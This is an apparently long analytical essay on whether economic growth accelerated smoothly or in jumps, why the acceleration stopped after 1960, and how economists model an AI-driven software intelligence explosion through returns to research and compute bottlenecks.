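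Three ratios are very little evidence, and one of them comes from animal brains. The forecast also varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The version of his model that adds four modes together gives a range of about two and a half weeks to four years.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth over the next hundred years. Output grew 37-fold. The four-mode sum predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold.

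The preferred version has since failed another test, this time by predicting too much growth. In that version, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when the formula puts growth halfway between the two modes' rates, at about 5.5% a year. World output grew by 2.9% in 2019. DeLong's series includes an extra factor of four between 1800 and 2000 for better and more varied goods, but this adds about 0.7 points a year, which closes only part of the gap.

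### What could cause a jump?

Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth didn't happen sooner is that a growth mode cannot start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He tentatively suggests that science set industry apart from earlier modes. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

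Roodman objects that Hanson's equation contains no such mechanism. Taken literally, the equation implies that industry was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago but was too small to notice. It makes growth depend on the date rather than the state of the economy, so it doesn't explain why industry began when it did. Roodman also points out that a continuing series of jumps would still lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings but doubles more than a hundred times faster than the last, the lengths of all future modes add up to a finite time.

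### How good are the ancient figures?

Hanson's preferred model misses the data by 1.7% on average, and a simple hyperbola misses by 10%. This difference isn't decisive, because his model has about eight adjustable numbers, the hyperbola has two or three, and the data contain errors much larger than 10%.

What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six long-run population datasets and calls the method behind them all "educated guess-work". Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that this is partly because later writers copied or adjusted earlier ones. He uses margins of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Early output figures are even less reliable, because they multiply a guess about population by a guess about income per person. DeLong, for example, inferred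 ancient incomes from the relationship between income and population growth between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War.

The hunting mode rests on especially weak evidence. Hanson's figure of half a million people in 750,000 BCE comes from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss, and Roodman found an arithmetic error in it. Weiss multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives about 9.7 million people. If that were the true number, there would have been more people then than at the start of farming, and the hunting mode would no longer show steady growth. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

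The smooth curve also rests on poor data. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Paul Christiano, who favours the smooth reading, replied with a calculation showing how much the case for acceleration depends on the estimated population in the year 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. The actual increase was far smaller (Kremer's growth rates imply about fortyfold), so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same pace gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is believable without any acceleration. A twofold error in one ancient population estimate could therefore account for the whole effect,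 and Christiano accepted that errors of this size are quite possible.

### Garfinkel's case for a break

Garfinkel estimated B from the population record, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. His estimate doesn't differ reliably from zero until he includes data up to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range is roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, B came out positive for most of the record, but mainly because of a single figure for growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE.

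He also showed that a positive B for the whole record doesn't by itself mean that growth accelerated gradually. In a world with no growth until 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards, the growth rate changes only once, but the same statistical method gives a positive B because the high growth rates all occur when population is large. The method can't distinguish a long acceleration from a single jump unless the data before the jump are good.

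Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong claim. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of exactly 1, as in Kremer's model. But any B above zero makes growth accelerate towards a singularity, and Roodman's estimate is 0.55. Evidence against a B of 1 may therefore not be evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel called this criticism "completely valid".

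That criticism doesn't undermine Garfinkel's estimates for the period before 1700, since they test whether B is above zero. But the estimates don't show that growth jumped, because their range reaches 0.5, which would allow considerable acceleration. Garfinkel didn't claim otherwise. He thinks we can learn little from the data about growth before industry, and he leans towards a break for other reasons.

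One reason is that the industrial revolution began in a small country. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and was about as advanced, yet historians find little new technology there in the same period. If growth depended mainly on the number of inventors, Britain was an odd place for it to take off. Garfinkel also notes that before coal, nearly all power came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much energy each person could use.

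The economic historian Robert Allen combines several such causes. In Garfinkel's summary, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, so labour-saving machines were profitable in England when they would have lost money elsewhere. England also had cheap coal to run them. Once inventors had learned to use coal, further invention could sustain growth, and the methods spread to other countries.

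Christiano was not persuaded by lists of causes. He argued that if seven different things drive growth and each changes at its own time, growth should accelerate smoothly, so anyone who believes in a jump has to explain why all seven changed together. He also thought that Europe's lead of a few centuries over China was ordinary luck on a scale of ten thousand years, and he noted that three exponentials fit the data since 1500 very badly, although those are the best data. Garfinkel answered that a change of regime could take centuries and need not follow Hanson's formula. The years after 1500 were also unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas let farmers in Europe and China feed many more people.

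The strongest evidence against a perfectly smooth curve comes from Roodman's own model. When he fitted it to output from 10,000 BCE to 1700, the probability it gave for the output of 1820 was about one in ten. That alone is only mildly surprising, but the model's errors in the nineteenth century and since 1960 come in long runs, which random shocks should not produce. Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, though he knows of no simple theory that produces them.

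Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Adding 2 to 100 is 2% growth, but adding 2 to 200 is only 1%, so B is −1 between these breaks. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries. These results leave out population growth, so they don't directly contradict Hanson's figures for total output, but they do suggest that constant percentage growth is not the natural state between jumps.

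Neither reading rules out another acceleration. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that a history of jumps still makes explosive growth this century plausible, though the case is somewhat weaker than with a smooth trend. Garfinkel thinks that someone who simply counts two jumps so far should put the chance of at least one more above 50%.

### Capital's part in the British break

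If growth had been accelerating for ten thousand years, capital in Marx's or Land's sense did not start the acceleration. Early farmers had tools and herds, but they had no class of investors whom competition forced to reinvest. Capitalism could at most have continued an acceleration that more people and more ideas had begun.

If the Industrial Revolution was a break from the earlier growth trend, something new caused it, and capitalism is a serious candidate alongside science and coal. But a market economy with large-scale industry was not enough by itself to cause a lasting acceleration. China under the Song dynasty, around the year 1000, had extensive markets, and Garfinkel cites a claim that it made as much iron as Europe did in 1700. Land's circuit of commerce and industry seems to have been present there, yet the boom faded.

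Growth accounting gives a more direct measure of what capital contributed in Britain. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts published these estimates in 1995, using a capital share of 0.4. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows the contribution from growth in capital per worker alone. All figures are percentage points a year.

| Period | Growth of output | From capital | From labour | From productivity | From more capital *per worker* |
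|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 1831–73 | 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Between the first period and the last, growth rose by 1.8 percentage points, and capital accounts for a little over a third of the increase. Until 1831, however, nearly all of Britain's new capital went into equipping a growing workforce, so each worker had only slightly more machinery than before.

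Productivity rose slowly too. *Factor Prices* (Antràs and Voth, 2003) cites Crafts and Knick Harley's 1992 estimates that it grew by 0.1% a year in 1760–1800 and 0.35% a year in 1800–1830. The famous inventions mostly affected cotton and iron, which were too small to raise productivity much across the whole economy before the mid-nineteenth century. Doubling productivity in an industry that makes 5% of output raises total output by only about 5%.

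Later revisions made the break look even slower. Using better figures for output and capital, and counting hours of work instead of workers, Crafts (2019) found that productivity had grown much less during the industrial revolution than economists believed forty years earlier. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2021) concludes that growth accelerated gradually, with no "take-off". This weakens Hanson's account less than it seems to, because a change that takes a century, though gradual to a historian of Britain, is very abrupt in an economy that had been doubling every 909 years.

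The accounts still give capital an important role, because new techniques were built into new machines. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2004) counted these improvements as technology and found that technology then explains the entire acceleration in output per worker. Steam contributed little, and its contribution came late. An accelerationist can fairly say that somebody had to buy the new machines, and did so in the hope of profit. But on these figures, buying more machines of the old kind would not have produced the acceleration.

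Economists also disagree about whether capital's share of income rose during the period. Giedeman argues that it did, and that growth accounts with a fixed share can miss technical progress that raises it. A machine that does a spinner's job, for example, may shift income from wages to capital as well as raise output. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share changed little. If Giedeman is right, the usual accounts understate how much the new machines changed production, though that change would still come from new techniques and not from accumulation alone.

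### Was the industrial revolution the singularity?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues that the singularity has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short blog post that he calls a "semi-crank pet notion", he identifies it with the industrial revolution and says it was over by the end of 1918. He argues that this period had the features writers usually expect of a singularity: technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, human life changed beyond recognition, old limits of distance and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines.

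Shalizi also finds the inhuman intelligences, or something close to them, in markets and bureaucracies. These process information on a vast scale, draw more and more of the world into themselves, and are indifferent even to the people who make them up. Land describes capitalism in much the same way, but Shalizi is more careful. He says these networks are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", and rejects "purpose" as too human a word for their tendency to expand. A price system can therefore reorganise the world without being a mind or developing into one.

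Shalizi is right that a change on the scale of an intelligence explosion has already happened once. World output took centuries to double before industrialization and now takes about two decades, and nobody in 1700 could have described the life of an office worker in 1918. This precedent is evidence against the view that such a transformation is impossible. His argument also weakens the assumption that it must begin with a machine smarter than people, since the nineteenth-century transformation happened without one.

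Shalizi doesn't define the singularity itself. Exponential growth, the first item on his list, never reaches a mathematical singularity. The other items have no thresholds, so most of them could also apply to the age of computers. The end date is the hardest part to defend. World population grew fastest in the 1960s, and *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023) puts the second peak of British productivity growth in the third quarter of the twentieth century. DeLong, whose output series Hanson used, adopts Shalizi's idea but divides the transformation into two stages, 1750–1870 and 1870–2010, which moves the end date 92 years later.

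## Why did growth stop accelerating in the twentieth century?

Growth stopped accelerating around 1960, whether it had been accelerating smoothly or in jumps. World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1968 and is now below 1%. World output grew by roughly 5% a year in the 1960s and roughly 3% in the 2010s. In the richest countries, income per person has grown at a nearly constant rate or a falling one. Capital kept accumulating throughout, so anyone who thinks it drives a feedback loop that accelerates growth has to explain why the acceleration ended.

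### The missed date

The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, the date von Foerster gave for infinite population, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The doubling times had stopped shrinking long before. The Spectator's *Should we fear falling birth rates more than over-population?* (2026) notes that world population doubled to two billion between 1800 and 1930, and doubled again by 1975. These doublings took 130 and 45 years. If B had stayed near 1, the next would have taken about 22 years and ended before 2000. It took 47 years and ended in 2022.

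People date the failure of the equation differently. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a 2019 essay based on conversations with Paul Christiano, says population left the curve in 1961. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still above the curve in 1994. The later dates are based on the number of people, which can stay close to the curve for decades after the growth rate starts to fall. The equation predicted growth of 1.7% a year in 1968, when actual growth was 2.1%. For 1993 it predicted 2.9%, but actual growth was about 1.5%. Population had moved above the curve in the 1950s and 1960s and did not fall back to it until the mid-1990s.

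Since 1968 the growth rate has fallen by more than half while the population has more than doubled. That makes B about −1, the opposite of the value von Foerster's group found. It also means the world gains about the same number of people every year, roughly 75 million in 1968 and 70 million now.

Alexander found a similar break in world output. His graph plots the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, on a scale that stretches out recent decades. If the count starts from 2100 instead, the last few points bunch together and nearly fit the old trend. Christiano's version still shows the break, and it doesn't depend on a choice of year because it plots doubling time against the size of the economy instead of the date.

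### Fewer children

The simplest explanation is that people stopped having more children as they grew richer. In Kremer's model, extra output feeds extra people, who have extra ideas. In 2000, the economists Oded Galor and David Weil explained how this link could break. When technology changes quickly, schooling pays better because educated workers adapt more easily. Parents respond by spending more on each child, and so they have fewer. In Galor and Weil's model, a larger population speeds up technology, so the accelerating loop eventually causes the fall in births that ends it. This fall is part of what demographers call the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones.

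Limits on how fast people can reproduce would soon have ended the acceleration anyway. Few countries have sustained a natural increase above 4% a year, and von Foerster's formula predicts faster growth than that for the whole world from 2002. Christiano suggests that England reached a similar limit in about 1650, when technology began to improve faster than people could multiply, so incomes started to rise along with population.

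The evidence for the demographic transition is overwhelming. Birth rates have fallen so far that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about shrinking populations. Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Rocha thinks this is unfair to von Foerster, who expected some form of self-regulation and wanted to show that nobody can predict an adaptive system from its past. Rocha makes the same complaint about Javier Birchenall's 2026 retrospective in *Science*, though he credits it with covering both the early successes and the eventual failure of von Foerster's equation.

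World output growth fell by two percentage points, and slower population growth accounts directly for a little under one of them. It doesn't explain why technology didn't improve faster as the population grew. In Kremer's model, 2.8 times as many people as in 1960 should improve technology 2.8 times as fast. But in the United States, Philippon finds that total factor productivity growth, excluding the effect of better-educated workers, fell from around 2% a year in the early 1950s to only 0.5% after 2010.

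Alexander answers that most inventions come from a few advanced countries, whose populations levelled off earlier than the world's. This would help explain the slowdown if the number of researchers there had levelled off too, but it rose enormously.

### Ideas became harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, measured how much growth each researcher produces:

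research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, roughly 35% a year, hardly changed between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose more than 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a decline of nearly 7% a year.

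"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in crop yields, in medicine and across firms. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth drifted down, so research productivity fell 41-fold. At that pace it halves about every 13 years, and the country has to double its research effort in the same time to keep growth steady. The blog Nintil points to a follow-up that applied the method outside the United States, so the result isn't peculiar to America.

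Relative to the progress made, research productivity fell much less in chip design than in the whole economy. Chip designers needed far more people, but chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, a roughly two-million-fold improvement. Their research productivity therefore fell by only about 13% per doubling. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by almost 90% for each doubling of productivity.

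According to Philippon, Alexey Guzey and several co-authors object that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. If progress means the number of transistors added each year, research productivity has risen by a factor of more than 100,000, based on the figures above. Both calculations are correct, but percentages are the right measure for a question about acceleration.

Two changes together explain the end of the acceleration much better than either does alone. New ideas became harder to find, so keeping up the pace took ever more inventors, just as the demographic transition stopped extra output from producing more of them. Harder ideas alone would not have ended the acceleration. In Roodman's model, ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom's figures imply, yet growth still accelerates (B = 0.15) as long as output also produces more people. The demographic transition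 alone would not have been enough either, because research effort kept growing after birth rates fell.

### More researchers and more schooling

If ideas got so much harder to find, it is odd that income per person in the United States kept growing at nearly 2% a year. In 2002, Charles Jones attributed about four-fifths of the growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 1993 to longer schooling and to the rising share of workers that advanced countries were putting into research. He attributed only about a fifth to growth in the population from which researchers come.

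The share of workers in research and the length of schooling can't rise forever. If research employs 0.5% of workers, tripling that share five times would take it past 100%. If Jones's proportions are right, growth of 2% a year would eventually fall to about 0.4% once both stopped rising. Philippon mentions another one-time gain, from women and Black men entering occupations that had been largely closed to them. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues attribute 20 to 40% of the growth in American output per worker since 1960 to this change.

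The twentieth century's extra schooling and research explain why growth held up for so long after its old source had weakened. But they make the lack of acceleration more puzzling, since they should have pushed growth upwards. This explanation also relies on a coincidence, because the extra effort had to grow at just the pace that offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Adding to productivity instead of multiplying it

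Philippon argues that productivity never grew at a constant percentage rate. He imagines two forecasters in 1983 who both know the record of American productivity since 1947. One expects it to keep growing by a constant percentage, and the other by the same amount every year. The second forecast is far closer to actual productivity in 2019. With productivity set at 1 in 1947, the yearly addition is about 0.0245, so by around 1988 productivity has doubled and its growth rate has halved.

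He ran similar forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, and the additive forecast did better in every case. Jones and colleagues later found that American data favour the additive model even in an analysis that initially treats it as unlikely, and that professional forecasts fit it too.

Philippon's explanation depends on how much one invention helps with the next. A better microscope may lead to new medicines, but those medicines don't help anyone build a better microscope, as exponential growth would require. He also considers what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s, which he links to electricity, had come twenty years earlier. American output per hour would be twice as high today if growth were exponential, whereas GDP would be about 15% higher if growth were additive, which he finds much easier to believe.

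If he is right, the slowdown in American productivity needs no special cause. But he accepts that this may not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity. The amount added to productivity each year has been about constant since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold, so each researcher now adds about one-twenty-third as much as before. This decline is smaller than the 41-fold decline found when growth is measured as a percentage.

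The model also doesn't explain why the additions sometimes jump, as they did around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Philippon puts the chance of a jump at 0.5 to 1% in any year. At those rates, the probability of no jump between 1933 and 2026 is about 40 to 60%, so the end of acceleration may be an ordinary gap between technological revolutions. Three jumps are too few to establish this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the change around 1960 is permanent.

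### Spending moved to slow sectors

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol drew attention to work that machines barely speed up. A string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did in Beethoven's day. Factory workers, meanwhile, produce more each year and earn more, so orchestras must also raise pay or lose their musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to radios. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching and nursing.

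Economic growth slows when people keep buying expensive services. Overall productivity growth is roughly the average across sectors, weighted by spending. Services made up about 40% of American consumer spending in 1950 and make up about two-thirds now. If productivity grows two percentage points faster in goods than in services, this shift lowers overall growth by about half a percentage point.

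The direction of Baumol's effect is hard to dispute, and the effect is large enough to matter, but it is much smaller than the 1.5-point fall in American productivity growth since the early 1950s. Baumol's argument also does not explain why progress became harder *within* fast-moving sectors, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips and crops. And it is a problem for anyone who expects machines alone to produce runaway growth, because as machines get better at making goods, the share of spending on those goods falls.

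### Did something hold capital back?

Capital per hour of work in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1947 and 2019, according to Philippon's additive model, which forecast it well. If the growth rate had risen with the capital stock as steeply as it did with world output in Roodman's estimate (a B of 0.55), it would have more than doubled, but productivity growth fell.

Capital accumulation made the decline in the growth rate more gradual but did not reverse it. Because higher productivity leads to more investment in machines, output per hour rises by increasing amounts even though productivity rises by equal amounts. With a capital share of 0.3, Philippon's long-run formula gives a B of −0.7 for output per hour, compared with −1 for productivity.

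Taxes, which an accelerationist might blame, may well affect growth, but they are a poor explanation for why it stopped accelerating everywhere. The American corporate tax rate fell from 52% in the early 1960s to 21% in 2018 without any lasting jump in the yearly additions to productivity. Philippon's comparison across countries is stronger evidence. With the American level of 1947 set to 1, productivity rose by 0.027 a year in the United States between 1991 and 2019, and by 0.026 in Denmark and 0.028 in Sweden, where taxes take a far larger share of income. It rose by only 0.012 in Japan, where taxes take a smaller share than in either Scandinavian country.

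Regulation is a more plausible explanation. Rules on building and nuclear power have surely stopped some profitable investments, and policy may have contributed to the slowdown in Japan and the euro area since the 1990s, which is larger than one would expect after they caught up with the United States. But a constant regulatory burden lowers s in the growth equation without changing B, so growth would be slower but would still accelerate. To cancel the acceleration implied by a B of 0.55 while the economy quadrupled, regulation would have had to cut the growth rate by more than half, and then keep tightening in every major economy at once. This explanation also conflicts with Land's own forecast that governments would be too slow to keep up, since it requires them to have held capital back for sixty years.

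Mismeasurement is another possible explanation, since official figures miss much of the value of free services such as search engines and online maps. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson tested whether it could explain the American slowdown that began around 2004. He estimated that the slowdown had reduced output by about $3 trillion a year, and published estimates of the internet's unmeasured benefits were far smaller. The slowdown had also reached dozens of countries, and it was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology. Mismeasurement would have to be even greater to explain the slowdown over the longer period. World growth in 2019 was less than half of what Roodman's equation implied, so statisticians would have to be missing more than half of all growth.

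The acceleration does not seem to have moved into computing, despite the rapid progress there. Moore's law describes a constant doubling time, so B was about zero even in computing, and keeping the doubling time constant took 18 times as many researchers.

None of these replies is enough to save the claim that capital accumulation by itself makes growth accelerate. They are consistent with the narrower claim that acceleration also required an input that capital could not yet produce.

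### Turning money into researchers

Alexander thinks growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to more people. Extra output had once meant more food, which supported a larger population and therefore more inventors. In his account, machines became a partial substitute for a larger population during the Industrial Revolution. A tractor can do the work of many farmhands, but it can't invent anything. Once extra output went into tractors instead, a rich society could get more researchers only by sending more of its people to college, which is slower and can't continue indefinitely.

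He described the singularity as "cancelled" and suggested that AI could bring it back. Money would buy computers, the computers would run AI researchers, and the researchers' inventions would make more money. These AI researchers wouldn't have to be much smarter than people, as long as the computing power available for research grew along with the economy.

This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that capital was accelerating all along, because it accounts for why growth could speed up for thousands of years without capitalism and then stop speeding up under it. It also meets the condition in Roodman's model that output must produce either more people or something that can do their work. A human population growing at under 1% a year takes more than 70 years to double, which is far too slow to supply a research effort that has to double every 13 years. Whether computers can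 supply it depends on how much research they can do without people and how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find. Alexander expected growth to eventually hit another bottleneck, though perhaps only after the world had become very strange.

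## How does an intelligence explosion differ from accumulation?

Alexander's loop still needs money to buy more computers. Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, doesn't require purchases, because the designer improves even if the number of machines stays the same.

### Reinvesting thought

A carpenter who buys a second saw gains little, because he still has only two hands. A better saw helps more, but only while he is sawing. If he gets better at inventing tools, every tool he invents afterward will be better, including the ones he uses to make other tools.

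Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* framed this difference as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power a system gains by using its thinking power to improve itself. People have always reinvested thought in books, schools and computers, but the brains that use them have hardly changed. Yudkowsky concluded that economic history is a poor guide to what happens when the designer improves, because it records a period in which everything else did.

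Part of his evidence came from evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, even though brain tissue takes a lot of energy to run. Natural selection would have stopped enlarging them if the extra intelligence had not kept helping our ancestors survive and reproduce. This is decent evidence that returns to intelligence did not collapse between apes and people, but weak evidence about machines that redesign themselves, because our ancestors did not use their intelligence to design better brains.

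*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", a range too wide to estimate an exponent from.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that has a set of tools, each of which helps to make the others, and keeps them to itself so that it can outgrow everyone else. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s. His team meant to use computer tools to build better computer tools, and it developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext. The team was years ahead of everyone else, but it didn't take over the computer industry.

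Hanson thinks we should expect this. He thinks most progress consists of a huge number of small improvements, which people in different industries make and then share or sell. A project that relied only on its own inventions would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. He also doubts that a single insight could improve all of intelligence, because the word covers many separate skills.

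Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The mouse helped engineers handle documents faster, but they still had to think with the same brains. If pointing and typing take up a tenth of an engineer's day, even a perfect mouse speeds up the work by only 11%. An AI that improves its own design improves the thinking that takes up the other nine-tenths. He also pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans have been to the moon. Hanson attributes that difference in achievement to language and culture, which let people accumulate each other's inventions, so he counts it as evidence for his own side.

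Both were partly right about the AI that came later. Language models learn from text written by millions of people and run on chips from a worldwide supply chain, as Hanson would have expected. But one improvement in training can make a model better at thousands of tasks at once, and a company can keep it secret, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. They disagree about which y matters in the growth equation. Hanson thinks a project's growth rate depends mainly on the size of the economy around it, while Yudkowsky thinks it can depend on the project's own intelligence.

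### When does a software loop accelerate?

Economists have since written Yudkowsky's question as an equation. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. Let R be research input, the amount of research effort that goes into improving the software. Then

growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · R^λ

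where c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and it slows growth in the same way as a negative B. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.7, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 62%, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

As long as people do the research, R doesn't depend on A, and progress slows unless companies keep hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips. The number of AI researchers then rises in proportion to A, so R can be replaced by A (with a new constant c′):

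growth rate of A = c′ · A^(λ − β)

This is the growth equation with B = λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ / β

is greater than one. Economists call r the returns to software research. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, so if r is above one, a round of research pays for a larger round than the last.

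Researchers usually estimate r instead of B because r is easier to estimate from past data. If research input and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year and software efficiency about 2.5-fold. Dividing the continuous growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an r of 1.07.

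The same division applies to the industries that Bloom and colleagues studied. On their figures, r was about 5 for chip design and below 0.5 for the American economy as a whole. Good's "unquestionably" would have been justified for a field like chip design if its researchers had multiplied along with its products, but in most other fields the feedback loop would have faded.

### An example

In the table, λ is 0.7 throughout, and β is 1, 0.7 or 0.5. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 100 days.

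| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 230 days | 100 days | 57 days |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 650 days | 100 days | 29 days |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 8.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |

At r = 1.4 the doubling times add up to 2.1 years, so the formula reaches infinity after that time. At r = 0.7 progress never stops but keeps slowing down.

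The table leaves out the jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Suppose the takeover immediately makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 12.5 days instead of 100. With r at 0.7, progress then slows with every doubling. After ten doublings, which take just over a year, it is back to its old speed, but software has become a thousand times more efficient. An r below one is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the loop can still change a great deal before it dies out.

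### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. They count research as fully automated when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume the company gets no more chips and never pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

In this model, automation initially makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. This range is based partly on a survey of just five researchers. After that, progress speeds up or slows down depending on r. Software efficiency is capped at somewhere between a million and ten million billion times its level at the time of automation, and r falls to zero as software approaches that cap.

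Their r differs slightly from the one above because they treat computing power for experiments as a second input to research, with the same weight as thinking. Only the thinking multiplies, so they halve λ. Their median λ is 0.6, or 0.3 after halving, and their median β is 0.25, so r is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Three years of progress at the recent pace is roughly the gap between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and the first version of ChatGPT. Both figures assume full automation and don't account for the chance that it never happens.

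The 60% is not the chance of a runaway, because a simulation with r below one can also reach three years of progress in one if the initial jump is big enough. At the median values, B is only 0.05, one-eleventh of Roodman's estimate for world output, and each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before. In the median case, most of the compression comes from the initial jump and very little from acceleration afterwards.

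The median of 1.2 is also fragile. Davidson and Houlden started from 1.4, an estimate for image-recognition software. They doubled it because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 and then 1.7 because the chips in their scenario stay fixed, and finally to 1.2 because the easy ideas run out. Each step is reasonable, but a few more adjustments of similar size could put the median almost anywhere in their range.

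Other estimates vary just as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists central values of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from image recognition and 1.89 from language models. Its own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. So AI software seems to be close to the dividing line, but the evidence doesn't show which side it is on.

### Does the loop run out of computing power?

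AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if computing power is fixed, extra researchers may end up waiting for their turn. Solow's economy has the reverse problem, because machines multiply while labour stays fixed. In both cases a lot depends on the elasticity of substitution, which for AI research measures how easily careful thought can replace experiments.

Suppose thinking and computing power start out equally important, and the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold. At an elasticity of 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold, and at 1 it rises tenfold. At 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

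Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that this changes the condition for an explosion. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion still requires r above one. If it is below one, the loop explodes only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Davidson and Houlden base their forecast on an elasticity of exactly one, which is the border between these cases.

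Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The companies appear to have substituted computing for staff, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58.

But the models grew too, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power each year. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. By that measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies kept shifting their spending towards them. Buyers do this when they can't do without the thing that is getting more expensive, so the estimate drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this one is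 statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thought can't replace experiments at all.

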